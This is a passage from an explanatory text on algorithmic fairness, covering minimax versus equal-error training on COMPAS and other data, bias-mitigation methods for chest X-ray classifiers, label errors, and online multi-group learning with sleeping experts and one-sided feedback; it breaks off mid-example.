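Diana and colleagues compared the two approaches on hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, treating the four seasons as groups. The task has no bearing on fairness, but it is a clean test because both methods could use linear regression and the equal-error method happened not to need negative weights. The only difference between the results was levelling down: equality raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst-predicted seasons without improving predictions for spring or summer.

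The two approaches can also give nearly the same answer. When Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group, the minimax model gave three groups almost the same error and white communities a slightly lower one. They explain that a minimax model usually equalizes at least the two highest errors, because otherwise it could reduce the highest by letting another rise. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* reports that, across many divisions of a population into groups, minimax training came close to equality on six measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, and did better on all six than ordinary training on a uniform sample.

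The difference was large on COMPAS. Diana and colleagues used 4,904 records to predict a new arrest within two years, protecting groups defined by race and groups defined by sex at the same time.

| | Error in the worst-predicted group | Error in the best-predicted group |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | About 32.5% | About 29.5% |
| Equal errors | 38–39% | 38–39% |

Every group had a higher error when errors were equalized than under minimax, including the group with the highest minimax error. But requiring equal errors explains only part of the increase. Anyone who knew each defendant's race and sex could reverse some of the minimax model's correct predictions in the better-predicted groups until every group had an error of 32.5%. This would raise the best-predicted group's error by three percentage points and leave the worst-predicted group's error unchanged.

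The other six points or so, which every group lost, came from the type of model. The equal-error method needed negative weights, so Diana and colleagues used a classifier that can handle them, and used the same one for the minimax method to keep the comparison direct. This classifier can only separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants with a straight line. The equal-error method found no way to equalize errors with such lines except by predicting everyone worse. The result is therefore a fair warning about what can happen when a regulator imposes equality on an ordinary training method, but it exaggerates how much accuracy must be lost to equalize errors.

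Diana and colleagues also measured the COMPAS errors *in-sample*, on the same records they used for training. Errors on new defendants could be higher, especially in small groups, since the theoretical limit on the difference depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. But in two larger tests, they held back a quarter of the data. The errors for bicycle rentals were nearly identical on the held-back data, and the worst error in detecting bad internet connections rose only from 0.22% to 0.29%.

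### Judging each group by its own best result

Minimax fairness compares groups' errors with one another, so a group whose outcomes no model can predict well may determine the result. This happened in the lender example, where minimax fairness ranked error rates of (14%, 15%) above (5%, 20%).

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) discusses two alternatives that account for what is attainable for each group. *Minimax group regret* minimizes the largest shortfall, where a group's shortfall is how far its error is above its own minimum. In the lender's case, the minimums are 5% for A and 15% for B, so the largest shortfall is 5 points under (5%, 20%) and 9 points under (14%, 15%), and the rule selects (5%, 20%). Minimax group regret is the performance-based requirement with the smallest allowance ε that any available predictor can meet.

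The other rule, which the paper proposes, is to calculate the share of its possible improvement over a baseline that each group receives, and maximise the smallest share. If the baseline error is 30% in both groups, the smallest share is two-thirds under (5%, 20%), for B, and 64% under (14%, 15%), for A, so (5%, 20%) is slightly better by this rule. With a baseline of 25%, these shares fall to 50% and 55%, and (14%, 15%) is better. Using the rule therefore requires justifying the baseline as well as the benchmark class.

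### Who should bear the false positives

The proof that no group does worse under a minimax model concerns total error, but ProPublica's complaint was about false positives. In the Broward County counts, total error differed by three percentage points between Black and white defendants, while false positive rates differed by 21. A regulator could equalize total error across groups, or minimize the highest total error of any group, and do almost nothing to address the complaint.

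A minimax model could even make matters worse for the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in a group would reoffend:

| | False positives | False negatives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-error model | 150 | 200 | 35% |
| Minimax model | 250 | 70 | 32% |

The minimax model makes fewer mistakes about this group, as the proof requires. It also flags 100 more people who would not have reoffended.

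Applying the minimax idea directly to false positive rates doesn't work, because a model that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues instead minimise overall error while keeping every group's false positive rate below a cap. They tried a range of caps on the COMPAS data:

| Highest false positive rate in any group | Overall error |
|---|---|
| About 37% (no effective cap) | Lowest attainable |
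| 5% | 39% |
| 0% | 44% |

A cap of 5% also keeps the gap between any two groups within five percentage points, without adding false positives in any group. Defendants in every group would have good reason to prefer it to an equal but higher false positive rate. However, the cap's drawback is larger than the overall error of 39% suggests. About 44% of the defendants in these data were arrested again, judging by the error of a model with no false positives. If at most 5% of the others are false positives, an overall error of 39% means that the model misses about four in five of the people who are arrested again.

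Choosing a cap therefore requires a view on how bad each kind of error is. Diana and colleagues suggest that a false positive may do more harm to an individual, because it can lead to mistaken imprisonment. Chouldechova, however, cites estimates from criminal justice research that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. The minimax proof works for any fixed weighting of the two errors, as long as both models use the same one, so it can't help anyone choose the weights. People who expect to be defendants may reasonably choose different weights from people who expect to be victims.

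Every figure in the dispute also depends on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. In the FBI statistics Chouldechova cites, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the measured error rates are wrong by different amounts in each group. Martinez and colleagues limit their method to problems where discrimination has not affected the recorded outcomes. A recidivism model could meet a performance-based requirement for every group while partly predicting where the police make arrests.

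## Chest X-rays: what happens when error rates are forced together

Patients and doctors both want a chest X-ray to be read correctly, so the case for equal error rates is weaker here than in a bail hearing. Researchers nevertheless began by looking for gaps in error rates between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained neural networks to predict 14 diagnostic labels in three public collections of chest X-rays. In every collection and for every label, the share of true cases the networks detected differed between groups defined by sex, age, race and type of insurance.

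In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) then tested what happens to patients when developers try to close such gaps. They knew of no earlier study that had compared bias-reduction methods on medical images.

### The benchmark

The researchers used two collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (376,206 images from Boston) and CheXpert (222,792 images from Stanford). They trained separate models to detect a fracture, a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and "No Finding" (the X-ray shows nothing wrong). They grouped patients by race (Black, White or other), sex, and four age bands.

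The main results concern the No Finding label, for which a positive result means the model classifies the patient as healthy. A false positive is therefore a sick patient classified as healthy, and a false negative is a healthy patient classified as sick.

They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all images, with nine alternatives:

- Two simple variants. One shows the model equal numbers of images from each group (data balancing), and the other trains a separate model for each group.
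- Four methods that push the model towards equalized odds.
- Three methods that give extra weight to the groups or images the model handles worst.

Ordinary training left two kinds of large gaps. The *AUROC* helps tell them apart. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the label above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUROC was much lower for older patients, so the model really was worse at telling which of them were healthy.

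The AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. But at a shared threshold, the model cleared a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, wrongly among the sick and correctly among the healthy. In the Boston data, 44% of Black patients' images have the No Finding label, against 35% of White patients' images. Infra-marginality produces this pattern, as it did in diabetes screening. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also links such differences to the shared threshold, citing earlier studies in which a model ranked patients about equally well in every racial group but made errors at different rates with the same cutoff for everyone.

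### How a penalty for unequal odds works

Ordinary training adjusts a model h to minimise a loss L(h), which measures how far its scores are from the labels. A penalty method minimises this instead:

L(h) + λ × D(h)

Here D(h) measures how far the model is from equalized odds, and λ sets how much that counts. In the simplest version, D compares average scores. Take all the images with label y, and let s_y be their average score and s_gy the average score of those from group g. Then

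D(h) = Σ distance between s_gy and s_y, summed over all groups g and both labels y

If D is zero, healthy patients have the same average score in every group, and so do sick patients. A second method compares the whole distribution of scores instead of the average. A third method trains another model to predict a patient's group from the score and the label, and rewards the original model when those predictions are wrong.

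Suppose there are two groups of equal size, younger and older patients, and a higher score means the patient is more likely to be healthy.

| Average score | Healthy, younger | Healthy, older | Sick, younger | Sick, older | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Blurred scores for the younger group | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same score for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

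The best way to reach D = 0 would be to move the older group's averages to 0.8 and 0.2. But that would also reduce L, so ordinary training would already have done it had it been possible. The penalty adds no information about older patients, but the model can reduce it by moving the younger group's averages closer together. A model that gives every patient the same score has D = 0.

Zhang and colleagues applied three of these methods to racial groups and gradually raised λ. When λ was large enough, the gaps in both kinds of error closed. No group simply did better at any value of λ, because whenever the model cleared more healthy patients, it also cleared more sick ones. At the values that equalized the odds, the AUROC fell sharply for every group and the scores became badly calibrated.

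Error rates could be equalized with less damage. If a model ranks Black and White patients about equally well, a separate threshold for each group should bring their error rates close together without changing the ranking. But, as in diabetes screening, doctors would then treat patients with the same risk differently. The penalty methods caused that problem too, because distorted scores shift the level of risk at which a doctor acts. Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting decisions are unlikely to match clinical guidelines.

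### Why worst-group training did not help

None of the three worst-group methods beat simple data balancing on any measure. One of them, GroupDRO, raises a group's weight when its loss is high, much like the regulator in the minimax game. The other two give extra weight to difficult images without using group labels, and their models were less accurate and less well calibrated.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, offer an explanation. (Empirical risk minimization is the technical name for ordinary training.) They prove that ordinary training already does as well as possible for the worst-off group under two conditions:

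- The groups are recoverable, meaning that the features reveal which group a person belongs to.
- The class of models is flexible enough that, for any two models in it, it also contains the model that applies the first to one group and the second to everyone else.

The proof is short. Let w_g be group g's share of the data and R_g(f) the model's error on that group, so that ordinary training minimises

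R(f) = Σ w_g × R_g(f)

If training produces f but another model f′ has a lower error on group g, we can build a third model that uses f′ for group g and f for everybody else. The two conditions ensure that this model belongs to the class, and its overall error is lower than that of f by w_g × (R_g(f) − R_g(f′)). This contradicts the assumption that f minimises the overall error.

So f is the best available model for every group. It is minimax fair and meets the performance-based requirement with no allowance. Reweighting the groups can't improve on it, because there is no longer a trade-off between them.

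Singh and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary training with the minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues on 36 tabular datasets, using five types of model. On held-out data, they ruled out, for all five types, that ordinary training's worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of one percentage point or more. On the training data, they could rule out such a shortfall for the more flexible decision trees, which were four or eight levels deep, but not for trees with only two levels.

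Unlike those models, an X-ray model usually doesn't have the group as an input, but the image itself reveals a good deal about it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) examined nine large models trained on chest X-rays. From the models' internal representation of the image, the researchers could recover a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942 and distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.90. For cases like race, where recovery is imperfect, Singh and colleagues prove a weaker result. If some rule in the class picks out a share k of a group without including anyone outside the group, ordinary training matches the group's own best model on at least that share.

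The theorem is about error on the training data. It doesn't account for mistakes that come from having a small sample, which are the main problem when the data are images.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same harm outside medicine. They tested fairness methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups and visible attributes as the labels. Every existing method they tried reduced accuracy for both groups, usually while improving the standard fairness measures. They describe this as more extreme than ordinary levelling down.

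Their explanation splits a group's error into three parts: noise N (people disagree about the right label), bias B (this type of model can't express the right answer) and variance V (the model learned from one limited sample and would have learned something different from another). The gap between groups A and B is then

|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

For a simple model on tabular data, noise and bias are the largest parts. Both show up in the training data, so a developer who balances errors there can expect the balance to hold for new people. A large neural network can fit nearly every training image. Most image collections also record only one label per image, which hides any disagreement. Noise and bias then almost vanish, and what remains is

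gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

This gap appears only on new images. During training, the model's error rate is close to zero for both groups, so a penalty on unequal errors has almost nothing to correct. The methods still narrow the gap on new images, but Zietlow and colleagues think this happens because the methods damage the model, since random or constant predictions satisfy equalized odds.

The explanation probably only partly fits the X-ray results. Zhang and colleagues stopped training once performance on held-out images stopped improving, so their models may not have fitted the training images perfectly.

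Variance usually falls as a sample becomes larger and more varied, so the proposed remedy is more data. Zietlow and colleagues created artificial data by using an image generator to blend a photograph with a few similar ones that had the same label, then giving the resulting face that label. During training, they repeatedly checked which group the model performed worst on in held-out photographs and added new images for that group.

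| Groups | Measure | Ordinary training | With added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women (10,000 training images) | Overall accuracy | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| | Worst-group accuracy | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| | Gap in true positive rates | 23.2 points | 25.0 points |
| Sex combined with the true label (160,000 training images) | Overall accuracy | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| | Worst-group accuracy | 61.7% | 68.1% |
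| | Gap in true positive rates between men and women | 22.0 points | 12.3 points |

With two groups, accuracy rose slightly but the gap in true positive rates grew, which an auditor applying equal opportunity would have counted against the remedy. With four groups, the worst-off group gained more than six points, but overall accuracy fell. This second result fits the theorem, because when a model can't recover the groups from its input, a real trade-off between them can remain and worst-group training can have an effect. One of the four groups, for example, is men without the attribute being predicted, and a model can't identify that group from a photograph without already knowing whether the attribute is present.

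Zietlow and colleagues advise developers to judge a model by its error on the worst-served group and to collect more real data for that group.

### Wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the labels were right. The labels came from a rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, which extracted diagnoses from the radiologists' written reports. The team picked 1,200 Boston reports that the program had marked No Finding, about 200 for each combination of sex and racial group, and a radiologist read the text of each one.

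The program was right only 64.1% of the time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it did by age. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, and the models also did worst and best on these two groups. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the age gap. But older patients also tend to have several illnesses at once, which makes their reports harder to label and their X-rays harder to read, so the match doesn't establish what caused the gap.

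Other labels in the same collection are also doubtful. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (2025) compared the CheXpert labeller with a newer program based on a language model. Their disagreement rate for an enlarged heart was 39.1% on the Boston data and 13.7% on X-rays from US veterans.

To see what wrong labels do to a fairness test, suppose a model's true error in a group is e, and a share q of the group's labels are wrong at random. The model appears wrong when it errs on a correctly labelled image, or when it is right about a mislabelled one:

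measured error = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

Suppose a model's true error is 5% in each of two groups, but 2% of the labels are wrong in the first group and 20% in the second. Its measured error would be 6.8% in the first group and 23% in the second. Even a perfect model would have a measured error of 20% in the second group, so an auditor who looked for the lowest attainable error would conclude that this group is hard to predict, when the actual problem is incorrect labels.

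That is a weakness of performance-based fairness. In the example of 900 and 100 people, if bad labels had caused the smaller group's 15% error, the (5%, 15%) predictor would still count as fair, and its owner would have no reason to correct the labels.

Label errors that follow a pattern can be worse, because the model learns the pattern. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to tell dense from less dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images by machine manufacturer and, in one group at a time, relabelled 30% of the patients in one of the two dense categories as not dense. They then measured performance against the original labels.

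When the label errors affected the largest group, which had 89% of the images, the result depended on whether the separate validation set used to choose the threshold also had errors. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 10% on that set. With correct validation labels, the model found 89.8% of the dense images in the group, close to the 91.5% it found when trained on correct labels. With the same kind of errors in the validation set, it found only 51.8%. Those errors made many correctly flagged dense images count as false positives, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 10%.

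The smallest group had 2.7% of the images. Errors in its training labels cut the share of its dense images that the model found from 92.3% to 75.0%, even when the validation labels were correct. The model had learned to give lower scores to that group alone, while the majority largely determined the shared threshold.

Auditors rarely have a clean set of labels to check against. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's confident predictions. This comparison shows the frequency and direction of likely errors in each group.

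### Scarce data and harder cases

A small sample can also make a group look harder to predict than it is. In the Stanford data, about 5% of patients are Black and 2.4% of their images show a fracture, or roughly 300 of more than 220,000 images. An auditor who trains a model on Black patients' images alone learns only what developers can achieve with this sample, which may be lower than the best attainable result. Zhang and colleagues found cases where data balancing beat separate models for each group, so using the separate model as the benchmark would sometimes have set the standard too low.

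Some gaps in error rates would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited data. Suppose the best possible risk estimate is 5% or 95% for every younger patient, and 30% or 70% for every older one. The best predictor is then wrong for about 5% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six ways in which groups can differ and found that the best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance in any of them.

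They suggest a more informative comparison, in which an auditor reweights the whole population to resemble the group in, say, age and symptoms, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the difference in performance disappears, the original gap comes from the mix of patients. However, a model that performs badly on a certain kind of patient can still pass this check, because it performs equally badly on such patients in every group. The comparison also assumes that the data represent the patients the model will be used on.

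### The evidence since 2022

Later research mostly supports starting with ordinary training, using carefully chosen settings and varied data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* compared 13 methods with well-tuned ordinary training on seven image collections. On held-out data, GroupDRO and a penalty on the gap between groups each made both groups worse off in five of the seven. Random augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, made both groups better off in all seven, although it was not designed for fairness.

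Two of the collections contain photographs of skin lesions, which the models classified as malignant or not.

| Collection and groups | Training | Overall AUROC | Worst-group AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, younger and older patients | Ordinary | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 |
| | Gap penalty | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| | Random augmentation | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, lighter and darker skin | Ordinary | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
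| | Gap penalty | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.018 |
| | Random augmentation | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.025 |

The penalty did clear harm in the first collection. In the second, it narrowed the gap with almost no harm, but augmentation still gave better results for the worst-off group.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested methods that edit X-rays to hide a patient's age or sex. The spread between groups did not differ significantly across six strategies, and the best editing method did about as well for the worst-off group as unedited images or balanced sampling. In *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (2026), augmentation and added patient information improved heart failure diagnosis and reduced the gaps between groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) changed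 the training data instead of the loss, which reduced the disparity in missed diagnoses between White patients and Black patients on Medicaid by about a third.

Some results are more favorable to methods that aim for equality. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026), balanced sampling combined with an adversarial method preserved a pneumonia detector's overall performance and reduced the excess of false alarms among women. However, detection of true cases improved more for men, so the gap in detection widened. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) studied software that turns raw scanner data into images. The software increased the disparity between the sexes by a median of 24%, and an equalized-odds penalty cut the increase to about 8%, with moderate effects on performance.

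Whether a model counts as biased can also depend on the measure. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (2025) examined nine models from a competition. Only the winner showed no bias in how well its severity scores agreed with radiologists', while the runner-up showed no bias on two measures of unequal error rates.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, explain when removing information about a patient's group from a model can help. Ordinary training uses this information only if it helps to predict the label. If new patients resemble those in the training data, the information helps to predict their labels too, so removing it cannot improve accuracy. Tests on chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans agreed with their proof of this.

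The exception is training data with a flaw that future patients' data won't have. Jones and colleagues degraded one group's training images and then tested the models on clean ones. Where images clearly revealed the patient's group, removing group information improved accuracy for the affected group without harming the other. Removing it helped little when the flaw was wrong labels or missing patients. The benefit is hard to confirm outside an experiment because the test requires clean data, and a developer who had clean data could train on it instead.

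## Honors classes and loans decided one person at a time

Developers train an X-ray model on a fixed collection of past images, but a school choosing students for an honors class and a lender making small loans decide about one person at a time. The school and the lender can learn from each result, but next year's applicants may differ from this year's. As in diabetes screening, people want these decisions to be correct. Blum and Lykouris study how to meet the performance-based requirement under these conditions when people can belong to several groups at once.

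Suppose a school wants to serve four groups well: girls, rural students, students from poor families and students still learning English. It can predict who will succeed from grades, a test, teachers' recommendations or a mix of all three. If it uses the test but grades would predict rural students' success much better, its policy is unfair to rural students because it could have used grades instead.

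### Group regret

After T students have arrived, T(g) of them from group g, the school can look back and see which rule would have served the group best. Its *group regret* is the number of errors it made on the group beyond the errors that rule would have made:

Reg(g) = (school's errors on g) − [min over f in F(g) of (errors of f on g)]

Here F(g) is the benchmark class for the group. It can include rules that the group or an outside organization has proposed. If the school chooses between rules at random, its errors are an average over those choices.

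For example, if the school makes 32 errors on 200 rural students and the best rule would have made 20, the group regret is 12, or 6 per 100 students. This rate is the allowance ε in the performance-based requirement. The aim is to make it shrink towards zero for every group, regardless of the order in which students arrive or how the population changes.

Two obvious methods fail. A standard learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best single rule for the whole school, but that rule may be a poor one for a small group. Running a separate algorithm for each group leaves the school with conflicting recommendations about a rural girl, who belongs to two groups. An error also has to count the same for every group the student belongs to, because Blum and Lykouris prove that satisfying all the groups could be impossible if each group's goal were instead a low average of its false positive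 and false negative rates.

### Sleeping experts

In the theory of learning from a sequence of decisions, a prediction rule is known as an expert. A *sleeping expert* makes predictions about some people and abstains, or sleeps, for everyone else. Blum and Lykouris saw that a rule intended for one group fits this description, so they could use existing algorithms for sleeping experts. The one they favor, AdaNormalHedge, works as follows:

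1. The school makes a copy of each rule for each group, plus a copy for the whole student body. Four rules and four groups give 20 copies. A group's copies are awake only for its members.
2. When a student arrives, the school picks one of the awake copies at random, favoring those with good records, and follows its prediction.
3. When the school learns the outcome, it updates the record of every awake copy by adding its own expected loss on that student and subtracting the copy's loss. A wrong prediction is a loss of 1 and a correct one a loss of 0.

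A copy's record R is positive if the school would have made fewer errors by always following that copy when it was awake. The algorithm also keeps a running total C of the sizes of the changes in R. The copy's weight is

w = ½ × [Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1)], where Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)² / 3C)

Suppose only two copies are awake for a rural girl, both with C = 30. The girls' copy has a record of 9 and the rural copy has a record of 3. Their weights are about 0.47 and 0.07, so the school follows the girls' copy 87% of the time.

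The reason this protects every group at once is fairly simple. The school picks copies in proportion to their weights, so its expected loss L is the weighted average of the awake copies' losses ℓ. It follows that

Σ w × (L − ℓ) = 0, summed over the awake copies

With these weights, gains in some records cancel losses in others. This keeps the sum of all the Φ values from growing much beyond N, the number of copies. No single Φ can exceed the sum, so exp(R²/3C) is at most roughly N, and R is at most roughly √(3C log N). Since C rises by at most 1 for each member of the group, every group's regret is at most of order

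√(T(g) log N)

The school can also add a rule later, for instance when someone notices that a group is doing badly. From then on, the school will do nearly as well on that group as the new rule does.

The method needs each person's groups as an input, so US lenders would have to define groups by features other than race or sex.

### What the guarantee is worth to a small group

With 20 copies, and ignoring constants, the formula gives these limits:

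| Members of the group so far | Extra errors | Extra errors per 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 173 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,731 | 0.17 |

If the best rule is wrong about 10% of a group, the school could be wrong about as many as 12% of a group of 10,000 and 27% of a group of 100. Actual results may be much better, but a guarantee that allows 17 extra errors per 100 people gives a minority little protection. If the minority makes up 1% of applicants, its members have this weak guarantee while the majority has a strong one.

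The number of rules matters much less than the size of the group. With 20,000 copies instead of 20, the limit for a group of 10,000 rises only from 1.7 to 3.1 per 100.

Sharing a system with the majority does not cause the minority's problem, because a separate school for the 100 students would have the same 100 outcomes to learn from. Starting with good rules, or with outcomes from similar students elsewhere, would help the minority, but making more errors on the majority would not.

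Predictions for small groups also improve faster if the groups' outcomes are easy to predict. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed data set, a group's extra error rate can fall in proportion to 1/T(g) instead of 1/√T(g). This happens, for example, when an available rule is the best possible for the group and no member's outcome is close to a coin toss. For a group of 100, again ignoring constants, this would mean about 3 extra errors per 100 instead of 17.

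### Too many rules to list

The original method keeps a record for every copy of every rule, which is impossible if the rules are, say, all linear formulas that combine a student's grades and test scores. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, solve this by giving each group one learning algorithm, which adjusts a single formula using that group's outcomes. AdaNormalHedge then chooses among the groups' current formulas. With K groups, the regret for group g is at most

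(regret of the group's own learner) + a constant × √(T(g) log K)

They tested this on census records, using linear formulas to predict income. The table compares each method's total squared error with that of the best formula for the group, chosen after seeing all the group's outcomes.

| Group | Members | One learner for everybody | With group learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,441 | 1.1% above | 1.3% below |
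| Black | 4,694 | 6.5% above | 2.9% above |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 11% above | 8.5% above |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 471 | 39% above | 38% above |
| Other | 406 | 44% above | 43% above |

The method can beat a group's best formula because the group's members also belong to groups defined by sex, age and education, which lets the method use different formulas for different members. The two smallest groups gained almost nothing. Their shortfall is probably exaggerated, since a formula with dozens of inputs, chosen after seeing only 400 or 500 outcomes, partly fits chance patterns. Acharya and colleagues add that the best formulas were similar across groups in these data, which left less to gain from treating groups separately.

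Predictions for a small group can improve a great deal when its outcomes follow a different pattern from everyone else's. In a second test, which predicted the medical costs of 1,338 people, the total squared error for the 274 smokers fell by about 60%, but it was still more than twice that of the best formula for smokers. The improvement was similar when people arrived in order of age instead of at random.

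This algorithm still has to list the groups, which is impractical if they include every combination of many attributes. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, avoid listing either groups or rules. Their method uses a search routine that looks for a group and a rule together to find where the current predictions fall furthest short. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm of this kind can succeed against every possible sequence of people, so the method needs some restriction. For example, people may arrive at random from a fixed population, or the learner may receive a list of possible applicants in advance.

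*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) improves the guarantee for random arrivals. Regret now grows roughly with √(dT), where d measures the complexity of the groups and rules and T is the total number of people. This limit does not shrink for smaller groups. With a million people, √T is 1,000, which is 10 extra errors per 100 in a group of 10,000, before multiplying by √d. The original method's limit for that group was 1.7 per 100. Efficient search can therefore cover far more groups, but with a weaker guarantee for the small ones.

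### When only a yes reveals the outcome

So far, the school has learned every student's outcome, but in practice schools and lenders see outcomes only for the people they accept. Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, because someone sorting apples discovers whether one is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, a spam filter, which rarely gets feedback on the messages it hides.

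To keep wrongful rejections from becoming permanent, the school has to explore, by admitting some students whom its current rule would reject.

Blum and Lykouris analyze a slightly harsher setting, in which the learner can see any person's outcome, but each look counts as one error. A school can do this by admitting the student, which adds at most one error. If the school picks these students at random, whatever the rules predict, it also gets an unbiased sample.

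The school should explore about T^(2/3) of its T applicants. Suppose it explores Tᵃ of them and makes Tᵃ errors by doing so. Its regret on those applicants is about the square root of their number, or T^(a/2). Each of them represents T^(1−a) applicants, so its regret over all applicants is about T^(1−a/2). The number of errors from exploring equals this regret when a = 2/3, and both are then T^(2/3). With a million applicants, the school would explore 10,000, or one in every 100.

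Overlapping groups make this harder. Blum and Lykouris offer three methods. The table applies their limits to a million applicants, four groups and 20 copies of rules, ignoring constants. K is the number of groups, and each formula omits a factor of √(log N).

| Method | Limit on group regret | Extra errors per 100, group of 250,000 | Extra errors per 100, group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School sees every outcome | T(g)^(1/2) | 0.35 | 1.7 |
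| Separate learner for each combination of groups | 2^(K/3) × T(g)^(2/3) | 6.9 | 20 |
| Shared learner, fixed phases | T^(1/6) × T(g)^(1/2) | 3.5 | 17 |
| Shared learner, adaptive phases | K × T(g)^(3/4) | 31 | 69 |

Separate learners work poorly when there are many groups. With 20 groups, the factor 2^(K/3) is about 100, and the limit exceeds 100 errors per 100 people even for the group of 250,000.

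The fixed-phase method explores one random applicant in every 100, regardless of group. A group of 10,000 then has about 100 members whose outcomes the school uses, so it gets the same weak guarantee as a group of 100 when every outcome is visible. The limit also gets worse as people outside the group arrive. If the total number of applicants grew to 64 million while the group stayed at 10,000, the group's limit would double.

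The adaptive method removes this dependence on the total. It ends a phase as soon as the phase has included T(g)^(1/4) members of any group g, and it gives each group its own random exploration point. It could then explore about one in ten members of the group of 10,000, instead of one in 100, so more of them might enter a class they aren't ready for or receive a loan they can't repay.

The adaptive limit is worse than the others in both columns. With four groups and 20 copies, it can fall below both the fixed-phase limit and 100 errors per 100 people only with more than about 450 million applicants. Its value is mainly theoretical, because it shows that a guarantee can avoid both the exponential factor and the dependence on T.

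Blum and Lykouris left open whether any method could reach T(g)^(2/3) for every group without handling each combination separately. Research since then has answered parts of the question:

- For a single population, Raman and colleagues show that regret under true apple tasting grows only slightly faster than √T. The learner does better than T^(2/3) because it sees the outcome of every yes without paying extra. They do not treat overlapping groups.
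- Acharya and colleagues extend the fixed-phase method to their more efficient algorithm, but the factor T^(1/6) remains. The algorithms of Deng and colleagues and of Okoroafor require the learner to see every outcome.
- Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, face a similar choice in recommending books and games, where a system sees ratings only for the items it recommends. Learning each combination of groups separately has a guarantee that can worsen exponentially with the number of groups. Pooling data by group can work better when people in a combination share the tastes of their larger groups, and worse when they don't.

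There may also be a limit on how far small groups can be protected. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) considers a learner that sees only the loss of the option it chose. The paper proves that an algorithm with the best possible overall guarantee can fail badly on an option that is rarely available. The proof uses one reliable option and many others that each appear briefly. Testing every new option would add too much loss, so the learner can miss a better one. This doesn't settle the question for loans, because one repayment or default shows how every rule would have done on that borrower. The proof also requires the number of options to grow with the number of rounds. The original question still appears to be open in late 2026 for overlapping groups with one-sided feedback.

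### Leaving the system or hiding a rule

Blum and Lykouris also ask whether groups would cooperate with a shared system. They imagine each group has a representative who wants as few errors as possible on its members and could take the group's rules and set up a separate lender.

The regret guarantee gives a group little reason to leave. Even if its representative knew the group's best rule in advance, the group would gain at most its regret by leaving, and that amount becomes negligible per member as the group grows. A new lender would also have to discover which rule was best, so even a group of 100 may have less to gain than it seems.

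A representative may still gain by hiding a rule from the system. Suppose group B is the whole population and group S is half of it, with members of S and other people arriving alternately. There are three rules:

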